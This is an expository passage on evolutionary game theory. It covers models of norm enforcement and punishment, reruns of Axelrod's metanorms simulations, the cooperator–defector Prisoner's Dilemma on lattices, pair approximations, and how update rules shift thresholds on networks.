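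The all-break state is unstable when the cost c is low because a single punisher among norm breakers then more than replaces itself. Before giving up, it turns an average of b/c norm breakers into bystanders, and it then becomes a bystander itself. Each bystander starts punishing before giving in to temptation with probability 1/(1 + a). The b/c + 1 bystanders therefore produce more than one punisher on average if b/c is greater than a, which for these values means a cost below 2.

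Kułakowski (2008), in *Cops or robbers*, added one assumption, that bystanders become less willing to start punishing as norm breaking spreads. The equation for z stays the same, and the equation for y becomes

dy/dt = xz(1 − z) − cyz

When almost everyone breaks the norm, the factor 1 − z is close to zero. A lone punisher then inspires hardly anyone to follow its example, so the all-break state is stable at any positive cost. The other steady states satisfy z(1 − z) = ac/b, which gives

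z = ½[1 ± √(1 − 4ac/b)]

These two states exist only if b is greater than 4ac. The state with fewer norm breakers is stable, and the other is a saddle point on the boundary between the two basins of attraction. The table compares the two models for a = 1 and b = 2.

| Cost c | Norm breakers in the first model | Norm breakers in the orderly state of *Cops or robbers* | Norm breakers at the saddle point |
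|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 18% | 82% |
| 0.49 | 25% | 43% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 30% | no such state | no such state |

As the cost c rises towards 0.5, the stable state and the saddle point move towards each other. They merge at 50% norm breakers and disappear, which is called a saddle-node bifurcation. A slight further increase in c takes the population from half breaking the norm to everyone breaking it. Lowering c again doesn't reverse this, because the state where everyone breaks the norm remains stable. Kułakowski suggested that a temporary amnesty could help, if it allowed former norm breakers to punish others.

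When c = 0.3, both states are stable. Solving the equations numerically shows that a population of only punishers and norm breakers ends in the orderly state if it starts with more than about 9% punishers. In the first model, a much smaller share would be enough.

The weakening of punishment creates a second stable state only because norm breakers cannot punish. Kułakowski also studied populations in which they can.

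| | Willingness to punish does not weaken | Willingness to punish weakens as norm breaking spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Norm breakers can punish | One stable state, no bifurcation | Transcritical bifurcation |
| Norm breakers cannot punish | Transcritical bifurcation | Saddle-node bifurcation, two stable states |

The result does not depend on the exact form of the cost term. If punishers give up at a constant rate, regardless of how common norm breaking is, the saddle-node bifurcation still occurs, but at b/a = 6.75c instead of b/a = 4c.

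### Simulations on networks

*Cops or robbers* also includes a simulation of 1,000 to 5,000 agents on a directed random network. Each agent has from one to five observers on average, and only they can punish it. Each agent also has a probability of breaking the norm (boldness) and a probability of punishing (vengefulness). When an agent breaks the norm, its boldness is set to 1 and its vengefulness to 0, and its observers then decide one by one whether to punish it. An observer who punishes reduces the norm breaker's boldness by a fraction β and loses a fraction γ of its own vengefulness. An observer who does not punish becomes a norm breaker too, with boldness 1 and vengefulness 0.

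When agents had two or more observers on average, the final boldness was a step function of the initial boldness. Below a threshold, almost everyone ended up punishing, and above it, almost everyone ended up breaking the norm. With one observer on average, final boldness rose gradually. In that network, about 37% of agents have no observers, so nobody can punish them.

Both the equations and the simulation produce two end states for some range of punishment costs. In the orderly state, some agents still break the norm in the equations, but none do in the simulation. The all-break state is stable at any positive cost in the equations, whereas in the simulation defection does not persist if the cost is low enough. The simulation also has no factor 1 − z. Instead, punishers become scarce where norm breaking is common because observers who fail to punish become norm breakers. The agreement therefore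 supports the general feedback, but it does not test the threshold the equations predict.

In *The norm game*, Kułakowski and Dydejczyk (2009) found that the step disappears without the rule that turns non-punishers into norm breakers. They treated the threshold as a measure of the norm's strength, since a norm with a higher threshold survives in a bolder starting population. Heavier punishment raised the threshold, and a higher cost of punishing lowered it.

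They were surprised that more potential punishers also lowered the threshold. They suggested that a larger audience can set off an avalanche of new norm breakers. In their version, a violation can be punished only once, however many people observe it, and every observer who declines to punish before someone else does becomes a norm breaker. If each observer punishes with probability 0.3, a violation seen by three observers creates about 1.5 new norm breakers on average, and one seen by seven creates about 2.1.

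The step also appeared on undirected networks that grow by adding agents one at a time. On one such network, the threshold was an initial boldness of about 0.53. The step disappeared when all links ran from newer to older agents, or all from older to newer. Kułakowski and Dydejczyk did not explain why. A likely reason is that norm breaking spreads from an agent to its observers, so if the observers are always older, or always younger, it can never return to the agent where it started, which would break the feedback loop.

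They compared the step with sudden changes in social statistics, such as the doubling of the US divorce rate between 1965 and 1975. This is weak evidence for bistability because they name an outside event that may have triggered each change, so the statistics may reflect only a sudden change in conditions. They also say that the rule about non-punishers clearly fits only two of their four examples.

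### Committed punishers and committed norm breakers

Rybak, Dydejczyk and Kułakowski (2009), in *The norm game on a model network*, varied the punishment (β) and its cost (γ) instead of the starting boldness. They used 4,000 agents with an average of five observers each, and spread initial boldness evenly between 0 and 1. A critical line divided the combinations of β and γ. Everyone ended up breaking the norm if the cost was above the line, and punishing if it was below.

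They then added committed agents, who never change their behaviour. Making 5% of the population committed norm breakers had no visible effect on the line. Making 2.5% committed punishers moved the line upwards, so the norm survived at higher costs. With larger committed minorities of either kind, the sharp transition became gradual, and they could no longer locate a line.

One likely reason for the difference is that the population produces norm breakers on its own whenever an observer declines to punish. In this version, an agent who has broken the norm or declined to punish can never punish again. The population therefore cannot replace the punishment that committed punishers supply.

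These papers don't add committed agents to the equations in *Cops or robbers*, but doing so gives a similar result. With a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0.3, the lawless state disappears when only about 1.5% of the population are committed punishers, while eliminating the orderly state takes about 23% committed norm breakers. The difference reverses near the saddle-node bifurcation, where the orderly state is close to disappearing. At c = 0.49, 1% committed norm breakers are enough to eliminate the orderly state, but eliminating the lawless one takes about 2.7% committed punishers.

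### Rerunning Axelrod's simulation for longer

To stop norms from collapsing, Axelrod added a metanorm, under which agents also punish anyone who sees a defection and does not punish it. Metapunishment lowers payoffs by the same amounts as ordinary punishment, and each agent's vengefulness applies to both. In all five runs of 100 generations, vengefulness rose to a high level and boldness fell. Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough, which amounts to a claim of bistability.

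Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, reprogrammed Axelrod's norms and metanorms games and ran each 1,000 times, with a million generations per run. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2010) report in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model* that nearly 70% of these metanorms runs ended in collapse.

| | Axelrod | Galan and Izquierdo |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of each game | 5 | 1,000 |
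| Generations per run | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Norms game | Three different outcomes | Norm collapses almost always |
| Metanorms game | Norm established in all five runs | Norm established in almost all runs at 100 generations, but collapsed in nearly 70% by the end |

Axelrod was therefore right about the norms game but wrong about the long-run behaviour of the metanorms game. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 45%, but the main problem was that the runs lasted only 100 generations. A thousand runs of that length would have led to the same wrong conclusion.

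Galan and Izquierdo calculated expected payoffs and found two stable states in the metanorms game. One has full boldness and no vengefulness, and the other has full vengefulness and a boldness of 4/169, the value of S at which the advantage 4 − 169SV is zero when V = 1. In the simulation, however, the lowest boldness above zero is 1/7. An agent with this boldness defects only when S is below 1/7, so S averages 1/14 when it defects, and each defection leaves it about 8 points behind the others. Selection therefore pushes boldness to zero.

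When nobody defects, vengeful and lenient agents earn the same payoff, so average vengefulness drifts at random, just as the share of reciprocators does among unconditional cooperators. The norm collapses when a bold mutant appears while vengefulness is low, but it can take far more than 100 generations for this to happen.

This also explains why, oddly, the norm survived in almost all runs over 200,000 generations when Galan and Izquierdo raised the temptation payoff from 3 to 10. With the higher temptation, an agent with a boldness of 1/7 falls only about 1 point behind when it defects, so occasional defections continue. Others can then catch and metapunish lenient agents, which keeps vengefulness high.

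The original payoffs made metapunishment unusually powerful. In one round, an agent can gain at most 3 by defecting but could in principle lose 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo divided both the penalty and the cost of metapunishment by ten, the norm collapsed quickly.

The collapse rate also depends on a detail that Axelrod did not specify. If all agents earn the same, the standard deviation is zero, and every agent technically qualifies for two copies. Galán and Izquierdo made two copies of every agent and deleted half at random, which adds to the drift in vengefulness. Mahmoud and colleagues made one copy of each agent, and only 128 of their 1,000 runs ended in collapse. In *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009) define an artefact as a significant result that comes from an assumption the modeller wrongly thinks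 is unimportant, and an error as a mismatch between what the developer believes the model is and what it is.

### Checking whether a run is long enough

In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009) show in *Techniques to Understand Computer Simulations* that many agent-based models fit this description, and that researchers can often learn about their long-run behaviour without calculating any probabilities. Axelrod's model has 64²⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁶, far too many to list. But because every trait can mutate, the population can move from any state to any other in a single generation. This is enough to prove that the share of time it spends in each state over the long run does not depend on where it started.

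As in the tit-for-tat model, mutation therefore prevents the outcome of the metanorms game from depending permanently on the starting conditions. *Axelrod's metanorms models*, an appendix by the same authors, notes that without mutation the starting conditions could matter forever. They can also matter forever in Kułakowski's network simulation without committed agents. Once everyone has a boldness of 0, nobody defects, and once everyone has a boldness of 1 and a vengefulness of 0, nobody punishes.

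The proof does not show how long a run must be. It relies partly on the possibility that all 120 bits encoding the agents' traits mutate in a single generation, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁴⁰. Izquierdo and colleagues therefore recommend tests for detecting runs that are too short. Researchers can run a model many times and check whether the distribution of outcomes is still changing. They can also start a few runs from very different conditions and compare how much time each spends in each state. If the results differ, the runs are too short, but passing these tests does not prove that they are long enough.

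Either test could have exposed the problem with running only 100 generations, if Axelrod had had the computing power. The same caution applies to some later results. Mahmoud and colleagues found that about 80% of runs collapsed at a mutation rate of around 0.005, but none did at 0.0001. They did only ten runs at each rate, and rarer mutations may just have delayed collapse until after the simulations ended.

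Galán, Łatek and Mussavi Rizi (2011) relied on the Markov-chain result in *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks*, when they simulated metanorms on about 6,000 networks of 50 agents. They ran each simulation for 50,000 generations and measured how long the norm was established or collapsed. From their payoff equations, they predicted that a norm would do better in networks with more triangles (groups of three agents all linked to one another), because a metapunisher must be able to see both the defector and the agent who fails to punish. They also predicted that, for a given number of triangles, more links per agent would weaken the norm.

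On average, the simulations matched both predictions, but norms also became established on some sparse networks where the equations predicted none. Galán and colleagues attribute these cases to local clusters and details of the selection rule. Some of these norms might also have collapsed in longer runs. Mahmoud and colleagues report that collapse took around 300,000 generations in the original game at the same mutation rate. The selection rule used on the networks is noisier, so collapse should happen sooner there.

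## Cooperators and defectors on a lattice: two absorbing states without bistability

On a lattice, cooperation can survive without reciprocity, reputation or punishment to make defection less attractive, because cooperators with cooperating neighbours earn more than isolated ones. Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, studied agents on a square grid who always cooperate or always defect. Their model can end with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting, depending on the temptation to defect and not on the starting share of cooperators.

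### The model and its two thresholds

Each agent plays its four nearest neighbours and itself, and adds up the payoffs. The payoffs are R = 1, T = b and P = S = 0, with b > 1. Strictly, a Prisoner's Dilemma needs P > S, but setting them equal leaves only b to vary. At each step, a randomly chosen agent picks a random neighbour and uses the Fermi rule to decide whether to copy it. The noise K is the inverse of the intensity of selection. Szabó and Tőke started from random mixtures on lattices of 200 × 200 to 1,000 × 1,000 sites, with opposite edges joined. The table gives the results for K = 0.5.

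| Temptation b | Long-run state |
|---|---|
| Below 1.2687 | All cooperate |
| 1.2687 to 1.6644 | Both strategies coexist, with fewer cooperators at higher b |
| Above 1.6644 | All defect |

At K = 0.1 the upper threshold was 1.8472. Both thresholds were lower when agents also played their four diagonal neighbours.

As in any model of pure imitation, all-cooperate and all-defect are absorbing at every value of b. But all-cooperate attracts only below the first threshold, all-defect attracts only above the second, and neither attracts between them. As b rises, the lattice therefore moves from dominant cooperation to coexistence to dominant defection, without showing bistability, the fourth pattern possible in two-strategy games. At b = 1.2, a large lattice ends in all-cooperate whether it starts with 10% or 90% cooperators. In coordination games, by contrast, the outcome on a lattice can depend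 sensitively on the starting share, according to the simulation website EvoLudo.

Much of the all-cooperate range comes from self-play, which gives each cooperator an extra payoff of 1 and each defector nothing. For the same lattice without self-play, at K = 0.4, Szabó and Fáth report that all-cooperate requires a temptation below 0.9520 and that cooperators die out above 1.07277. In a Prisoner's Dilemma the temptation exceeds the reward of 1, so no Prisoner's Dilemma ends in all-cooperate here. Cooperators survive alongside defectors only if the temptation exceeds the reward by less than about 7%.

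### How clusters survive

Near the upper threshold, cooperators survive in scattered colonies. In the version with self-play, a cooperator on the straight edge of a large colony earns 4, from three neighbours and itself. The defector facing it touches only one cooperator and earns b, so the colony tends to expand. But random copying makes the edge ragged. A defector in a notch touches two or three cooperators and earns 2b or 3b, about 3.3 or 5.0 at b = 1.66. A defector with three cooperating neighbours earns more than any of them. Colonies therefore grow in some places and shrink in others, and they drift, merge, split and sometimes vanish.

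Near the lower threshold, the small groups are made up of defectors. A lone defector earns 4b and its neighbours earn 4 each, so a neighbour soon copies it. The two defectors then earn only 3b each, which is less than their neighbours' 4 if b is below 4/3. At b = 1.2687 and K = 0.5, such a pair loses a defector before it gains one about 60% of the time. If the original defector becomes a cooperator, the lone defector has in effect moved by one site. These groups wander across the lattice, and below the threshold they disappear faster than they split.

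Some noise (K) helps cooperators on the square lattice. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki found in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* that the upper threshold without self-play peaks near K = 0.32 and falls to 1 when noise is very low or very high. Szabó and Fáth report that at b = 1.03, cooperators survive only if K is between about 0.08 and 1.15.

On the kagome lattice, where agents also have four neighbours but the links form triangles that meet at their corners, the upper threshold is highest without noise, at b = 3/2. Suppose three cooperators fill one triangle, and a defector in the next triangle copies the cooperator at the corner the two triangles share. That corner agent then earns 3, and the last defector in the second triangle earns 2b. If b is below 3/2, that defector is likely to convert too, completing a second triangle of cooperators.

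### Pair approximation

A mean-field equation for the share of cooperators, x, cannot represent colonies. The pair approximation goes one step further by also tracking pairs of neighbours. If C stands for a cooperator and D for a defector, the frequencies of neighbouring pairs are

p(CC) = x² + e

p(CD) = p(DC) = x(1 − x) − e

p(DD) = (1 − x)² + e

The number e measures clustering. At e = 0, neighbours are no more alike than randomly chosen agents, and the model reduces to the mean-field equation.

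Whether one agent copies another depends on both their payoffs, and so on their six other neighbours. The approximation assumes that once we know an agent's strategy, the strategies of its neighbours are independent of one another. The frequency of three strategies in a row is then

p(s₁s₂s₃) = p(s₁s₂) p(s₂s₃)/p(s₂)

Larger groups follow in the same way. Adding up the effects of all possible copying events gives one equation for x and one for e.

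The following calculation, which is not from these papers, uses the approximation to find the upper threshold without self-play. When cooperators are nearly extinct, a defector next to one has only defectors as its other neighbours, so it earns b. The cooperator earns n, the number of cooperators among its three other neighbours, each of whom cooperates with probability q. If the cooperator considers copying the defector, it does so with probability

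g(n) = 1/(1 + exp[(n − b)/K])

If the defector considers copying the cooperator, it does so with probability 1 − g(n). At the threshold, these conversions balance, so g(n) must average 1/2. The number of neighbouring cooperator pairs must also be steady. Each new cooperator adds one pair and each lost cooperator removes n, so n × g(n) must average 1/2 too. For K = 0.4, the two conditions give q = 0.52 and a threshold of b = 1.57, far above the simulated b = 1.07.

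*Game theory and physics* (Hauert and Szabó, 2005) provides a check on this method. It uses the payoffs R = 1, T = 1 + r, P = 0 and S = −r, where r is the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit minus the cost. With these payoffs, the same two conditions give a threshold of r = 0.290, the value the paper reports for the pair approximation.

| Model | Noise K | Upper threshold in simulations | Pair approximation |
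|---|---|---|---|
| Szabó and Tőke, with self-play | 0.5 | b = 1.6644 | b = 2.51 (calculated) |
| Szabó and Fáth, without self-play | 0.4 | b = 1.0728 | b = 1.57 (calculated) |
| Hauert and Szabó, without self-play | 0.1 | r = 0.0211 | r = 0.290 |

In Hauert and Szabó's game, the pair approximation implies that cooperators survive if the benefit of cooperation is at least 4.4 times its cost, but in the simulations the benefit has to be at least 48 times the cost. For Szabó and Tőke's lower threshold, the same kind of calculation gives 1.16 instead of 1.2687. The approximation therefore extends the range of coexistence too far at both ends.

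The error at the upper threshold comes partly from the loops in a square lattice. Two cooperators in the same colony often share a defecting neighbour, who exploits both. The approximation ignores these loops, so when cooperators are rare, each defector in it has at most one cooperator to exploit.

Larger clusters capture some of these loops. The 2 × 2 version tracks the frequencies of all arrangements of four neighbouring sites, which symmetry reduces to five independent numbers. It estimates the frequency of a larger arrangement by multiplying the frequencies of overlapping blocks and dividing by the frequency of the overlap, as the pair version does with single sites. Szabó and Tőke used clusters of up to six sites, which required 20 numbers.

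For K = 0.4 without self-play, Szabó and Fáth report that a 3 × 3 cluster predicts a threshold of 1.0661, less than 1% below the simulated value. The 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 versions also reproduce the benefit of moderate noise, whereas the pair approximation predicts that the threshold rises to 2 as noise disappears. None of the three correctly predicts how cooperation declines near the threshold. The 2 × 2 version predicts a sudden jump to all-defect and the 3 × 3 version predicts a linear decline, but in the simulations the decline is continuous and gets steeper near the threshold.

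### Directed percolation and small lattices

The shape of this decline is typical of directed percolation, the standard class of continuous transitions into an absorbing state. A simple example is the contact process, an epidemic model in which infected sites infect their neighbours and recover at a fixed rate. If the infection rate is too low, the infection dies out and cannot return. Rare cooperators spread and vanish in a similar way, as do rare defectors at the lower threshold.

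Peter Grassberger and Hans-Karl Janssen conjectured that a system belongs to this class if it has a single kind of activity, short-range interactions, one absorbing state and no special symmetry. Szabó and Tőke's lattice has two absorbing states, but a range of coexistence separates them, so only one is close at each threshold. In two dimensions, the share of the disappearing strategy should be proportional to

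|b − threshold|^0.583

At K = 0.5, Szabó and Tőke measured exponents of 0.59 ± 0.03 at the upper threshold and 0.62 ± 0.05 at the lower one, both consistent with directed percolation. At K = 0.1, they found the expected curve only at the upper threshold. They attributed the difference to how defectors' rates of movement and splitting change with b at low noise.

The theory also explains why simulations near a threshold are difficult. With the exponents Szabó and Fáth give, when the system is ten times closer to the threshold, the rare strategy is about four times rarer, correlations reach about five times as far, and the population takes about 20 times as long to settle. Szabó and colleagues therefore used lattices of up to 2,000 × 2,000 sites.

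As in well-mixed coexistence games, chance eventually eliminates one strategy on any finite lattice. If the long-run share of cooperators is 5%, a 20 × 20 lattice has only about 20 of them, perhaps in one or two colonies, and chance can remove them all in a short time. Where neither strategy is rare, a small lattice can resemble a bistable system, with some runs ending in all-cooperate and others in all-defect. A larger lattice makes the mixture last longer, whereas in a bistable system it would make the outcome from a given start more predictable.

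Weak selection can have the same effect on larger lattices. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, show two simulations of 10,000 agents with T = 1.7, R = 1 and P = S = 0. The two strategies coexisted at a selection strength of 0.1, but at 0.01 the population behaved much as under neutral drift and quickly became homogeneous.

### Updating all at once

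Martin Nowak and Robert May introduced this kind of lattice game in 1992, with a different update rule. In their main version, each agent plays its eight nearest neighbours and itself, and then all agents update their strategies simultaneously by unconditional imitation.

With this rule, the starting share of cooperators often affects the final share. Szabó and Fáth explain that for most values of b the lattice settles into a fixed or blinking pattern, and the number of cooperators in it depends on the start. These patterns are very numerous and cover a wide range of cooperation levels, so this is not bistability between all-cooperate and all-defect.

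A small lattice can nevertheless appear to have a threshold share. When b is between 2 and 3, colonies can no longer advance along straight edges, but a rectangular block of at least 3 × 3 cooperators can survive. If cooperators start with a share x, the probability that a given 3 × 3 block is all cooperators is x⁹. The table gives the expected number of such blocks at the start.

| Starting share of cooperators | 100 × 100 lattice | 1,000 × 1,000 lattice |
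|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 20 |
| 50% | 20 | 2,000 |

On the smaller lattice, cooperators would usually die out if they started at 30% of the population and survive if they started at 50%. On the larger lattice, some would probably survive from either starting share. The apparent threshold falls as the lattice grows, whereas a true threshold would stay the same.

Shigaki, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of Initial Fraction of Cooperators on Cooperative Behavior*, found that starting with relatively few cooperators could lead to a higher final level of cooperation than starting with more. They divide each run into an early period in which cooperators endure and a later one in which they expand.

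### Updating one at a time

In 1993, Huberman and Glance objected in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* that real societies have no global clock to make everyone update at once. They repeated one of Nowak and May's simulations on a 99 × 99 lattice with a single defector in the centre. With simultaneous updating, they got the same intricate, symmetrical pattern of cooperators and defectors. When they updated one agent at a time, every agent was defecting within about a hundred generations. They reported the same outcome whenever the starting population contained at least one defector.

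Timing matters so much because of the payoffs along a straight front. A defector on the front has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b, while each cooperator facing it earns 6, from five cooperating neighbours and itself. If b is below 2, simultaneous updating converts the whole row of defectors at once, and the front stays straight as it advances.

If agents update one at a time, the first defector to convert becomes a lone cooperator sticking out from the front. The defectors on either side of it then touch four cooperators and earn 4b, while its best-scoring cooperating neighbour earns 7. If b is above 1.75, the lone cooperator goes back to defecting at its next turn, so the front cannot advance. Defectors can still break through where the front is irregular. When b is above 1.8, a defector touching five cooperators earns 5b, more than the 9 a cooperator earns when all its neighbours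 cooperate.

Saif and Gade (2009), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates*, summarise the reply by Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May, who found that cooperation also survives one-at-a-time updating for some values of b. Simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating lead to different long-run states only when b is between 1.8 and 2. Nowak and his colleagues also argued that simultaneous updating suits many biological populations, in which a phase of interaction is followed by a phase of reproduction.

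Szabó and Tőke's results support the first part of this reply, because cooperators survive over a range of b even though agents update one at a time. Huberman and Glance were right that the patterns between 1.8 and 2 depend on simultaneous updating, but spatial cooperation in general doesn't require it. They also found that cooperation increased when agents updated one at a time but responded to out-of-date scores, and increased further with longer delays.

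### Between the two extremes

Saif and Gade studied the range between these two methods by keeping Nowak and May's game and copying rule but letting each agent update with probability p at each step. At p = 1 all agents update together, and when p is very small they update almost one at a time. Most of their simulations used b = 1.83 and started with 70% cooperators.

They estimated that on a very large lattice, everyone ends up defecting when p is below 0.868, while cooperators and defectors coexist above that value. Cooperation at this b therefore collapses if more than about 13% of agents skip each update. The long-run share of cooperators jumps at the threshold instead of falling smoothly to zero, so this is not a directed percolation transition.

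Just below the transition, the mixture could last for more than a million steps before collapsing, so a shorter run would have wrongly suggested permanent coexistence. A small lattice could mislead in the opposite direction, since the mixture still collapsed on a 60 × 60 lattice at p = 0.8925, where cooperators should survive on a very large one.

A sudden jump can be a sign of bistability, and Saif and Gade looked for further evidence by raising and lowering p in small steps. They kept a tiny fraction of cooperators in the population so that it could recover from all-defect. Near the transition, the share of cooperators depended on whether p was rising or falling, as it would if both all-defect and the mixture were locally stable. This difference shrank when they waited longer at each step, so at least part of it came from the population adjusting slowly.

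The starting share of cooperators made no difference in the reported tests, which varied it from 50% to 90%. But none of those tests started with cooperators in the minority, and such starts would be the most likely to end in all-defect if that state has a basin of attraction. Even if it does, the other stable state at this b is a mixture, not all-cooperate.

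## How the update rule moves the threshold on networks

In a large well-mixed population, the usual update rules all give the same threshold share. On a network, the threshold can differ between rules, and the same network can raise it under one rule and lower it under another. For regular networks, in which every agent has the same number of neighbours k, an equation gives the size of the shift.

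### The replicator equation on graphs

In 2006, Ohtsuki and Nowak, in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, worked out how strategies spread on regular networks under four update rules:

- **Birth–death.** An agent reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and its copy replaces a random neighbour. This is the Moran process on a network.
- **Death–birth.** A random agent dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness.
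- **Imitation.** A random agent keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, again in proportion to fitness.
- **Pairwise comparison.** A random agent compares itself with one neighbour and applies the Fermi rule. The results are the same as for birth–death updating.

They used the pair approximation and assumed weak selection. The share x of a strategy then changes slowly, while the arrangement of neighbours settles quickly. Because copies end up next to their originals, like agents cluster. The chance that a neighbour of an agent uses the same strategy is

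x + (1 − x)/(k − 1)

For example, if 10% of agents are reciprocators and everyone has ten neighbours, 20% of a reciprocator's neighbours are reciprocators too.

In the resulting replicator equation, strategy A gains an amount H when it meets B, and B loses the same amount when it meets A.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | a | b + H |
| B | c − H | d |

Cassese (2018), in *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, writes out the correction for each rule. With the terms regrouped, it is

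birth–death: H = (a + b − c − d)/(k − 2)

imitation: H = [(k + 3)(a − d) + 3(b − c)]/[(k + 3)(k − 2)]

death–birth: H = [(k + 1)(a − d) + (b − c)]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)]

The correction adds H to A's payoff advantage at every share, so it shifts the threshold without changing the slope:

threshold on the network = x* − H/(a − b − c + d)

In the four-round game between tit-for-tat and always-defect, a = 12, b = 3, c = 8 and d = 4, so the well-mixed threshold is 1/5. With ten neighbours, H is 0.375 under birth–death updating, 0.86 under imitation and 0.94 under death–birth. Dividing H by 5 gives the shift in the threshold. The table also includes the stag hunt in which a shared stag is worth 4 and a hare 3.

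| Update rule | Tit-for-tat, k = 10 | Tit-for-tat, k = 4 | Stag hunt, k = 10 | Stag hunt, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of these, well-mixed | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Birth–death | 0.125 | none | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Imitation | 0.03 | none | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Death–birth | 0.01 | none | 0.73 | 0.70 |

With four neighbours, H is at least 1.5 in the tit-for-tat game under all three rules, and the formula gives a negative threshold. Reciprocators then do better than defectors whatever their share of the population, so all-defect no longer attracts and the game is no longer bistable. In the stag hunt, birth–death updating gives a threshold of 1, so hare hunters take over from any mixed start and all-stag no longer attracts. Under death–birth updating, the same network makes it slightly easier for stag hunters to take over.

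### Why the rules differ

The size of the correction depends on whom an agent competes with. When a reciprocator and a defector are neighbours on a network where each agent has ten neighbours, each has nine others. Because of clustering, those nine include, on average, one extra agent of its own type, and the remaining eight are like a random sample of the population.

Under birth–death updating and pairwise comparison, these two neighbours compete with each other. The reciprocator gets 3 from the defector and 12 from the extra reciprocator, for a total of 15. The defector gets 8 from the reciprocator and 4 from the extra defector, for a total of 12. H is this difference of 3 divided by the eight random encounters, or 0.375 per encounter.

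Under death–birth updating, both rivals are neighbours of the agent that has just died, and in a network with few short loops they don't play each other. The reciprocator still gets 12 from its extra neighbour and the defector still gets 4, but the defector no longer earns 8 by exploiting its rival. The difference is close to 8, so H is close to 1. The exact value is slightly lower because both rivals also played the agent that died.

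The formula implies that birth–death updating multiplies the distance between the threshold and one half by k/(k − 2). With ten neighbours this factor is 1.25, so a threshold of 0.20 moves to 0.125 and one of 0.75 moves to 0.81. A threshold of one half does not move. Birth–death updating therefore enlarges the basin of the risk-dominant strategy, which is already the larger one. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* reaches a related conclusion for a broader class of networks, showing that they never change which of two strategies selection favours under birth–death updating and weak selection.

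Death–birth updating depends mainly on a − d, the difference between what each strategy earns against itself, so it tends to help the strategy that earns more when everyone uses it, even if that strategy is riskier. In Ohtsuki and Nowak's example of a coordination game, two A players get a each, two B players get 2 each, and when an A player meets a B player, A gets 0 and B gets 1. In a well-mixed population, B has the larger basin whenever a is below 3. Under death–birth updating with three neighbours, A has the larger basin once a exceeds 2.5.

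### Bistable ranges in repeated games

In *Direct reciprocity on graphs*, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007) applied the equation to reciprocators and defectors for a range of benefits and costs. The letter b now stands for the benefit an agent gives its partner by cooperating, and c for the cost to the agent. The table gives their results for pairs that have a 50% chance of playing another round after each one, and so play two rounds on average.

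| Update rule and neighbours | All-reciprocate attracts if b/c exceeds | All-defect stops attracting if b/c exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 2 | no limit |
| Birth–death, k = 10 | 2.11 | 11 |
| Birth–death, k = 3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Death–birth, k = 10 | 1.83 | 5.29 |
| Death–birth, k = 3 | 1.55 | 1.86 |

The game is bistable when the ratio is between the two values in each row, and the starting share affects the outcome only in that range. On a network the range is finite, and it shrinks as agents have fewer neighbours. With three neighbours and death–birth updating, any mixed start leads to all-defect at a ratio of 1.5 and to reciprocity at a ratio of 1.9.

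The network affects the threshold less when games last longer. If the chance of another round is 0.9, all-reciprocate is an attractor in a well-mixed population once b/c exceeds 1.11, and none of the networks in the study moves that threshold by more than 0.06. Ohtsuki and Nowak conclude that either few neighbours or many rounds can be enough to sustain cooperation.

These thresholds hold for weak selection on very large networks. With only 100 agents and w = 0.01, the odds of ending in all-cooperate or all-defect would be close to those under neutral drift, whatever threshold the equation gives.

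### The b/c > k rule

The best-known result concerns the one-shot game with the same costs and benefits, often called the donation game. The payoffs are R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. In a well-mixed population, cooperating always puts an agent behind by c. Adding H gives the cooperators' advantage on a network:

birth–death: −kc/(k − 2)

imitation: k[b − (k + 2)c]/[(k + 3)(k − 2)]

death–birth: k(b − kc)/[(k + 1)(k − 2)]

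Cooperators never win under birth–death updating. They win under death–birth updating if the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, exceeds the number of neighbours, k, and under imitation if it exceeds k + 2. With four neighbours, the benefit must be more than four times the cost under death–birth updating and more than six times the cost under imitation.

None of the three expressions contains x, so this game has no threshold share under any of the rules. Raising b/c past k switches the attracting state from all-defect to all-cooperate, but no ratio makes both states attracting. When b/c = k, selection cancels out and the population drifts.

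Other one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas can become bistable on a network. Ohtsuki and Nowak give an example with three neighbours and death–birth updating in which the threshold is 5/7. The payoffs T = 6, R = 5, P = 2 and S = 0 provide another. In a well-mixed population with a fraction x of cooperators, the advantage of cooperating is x − 2, which is always negative. With three neighbours, the network adds H = 1.5 to this advantage, making it x − 0.5, so cooperators take over if they start above one half. With four neighbours, H falls to 0.9 and defectors win from any mixed start.

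### How well the equation holds up

The pair approximation overestimates the range in which cooperators survive on a square lattice under strong selection, so it is reasonable to doubt it here. *Analytical Framework for the Approximate Master Equation* (Takiguchi and Hasegawa, 2026) tested it with the more detailed approximate master equation, which sorts agents by strategy and by exactly how many of their neighbours defect. The pair approximation captures only the mean and variance of that number.

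Under pairwise comparison and weak selection, cooperators in the donation game always decline. Deriving this result doesn't require the pair approximation, because agents under weak selection copy one another almost at random. For random copying, the relevant fractions of unlike neighbours follow from simple balance conditions.

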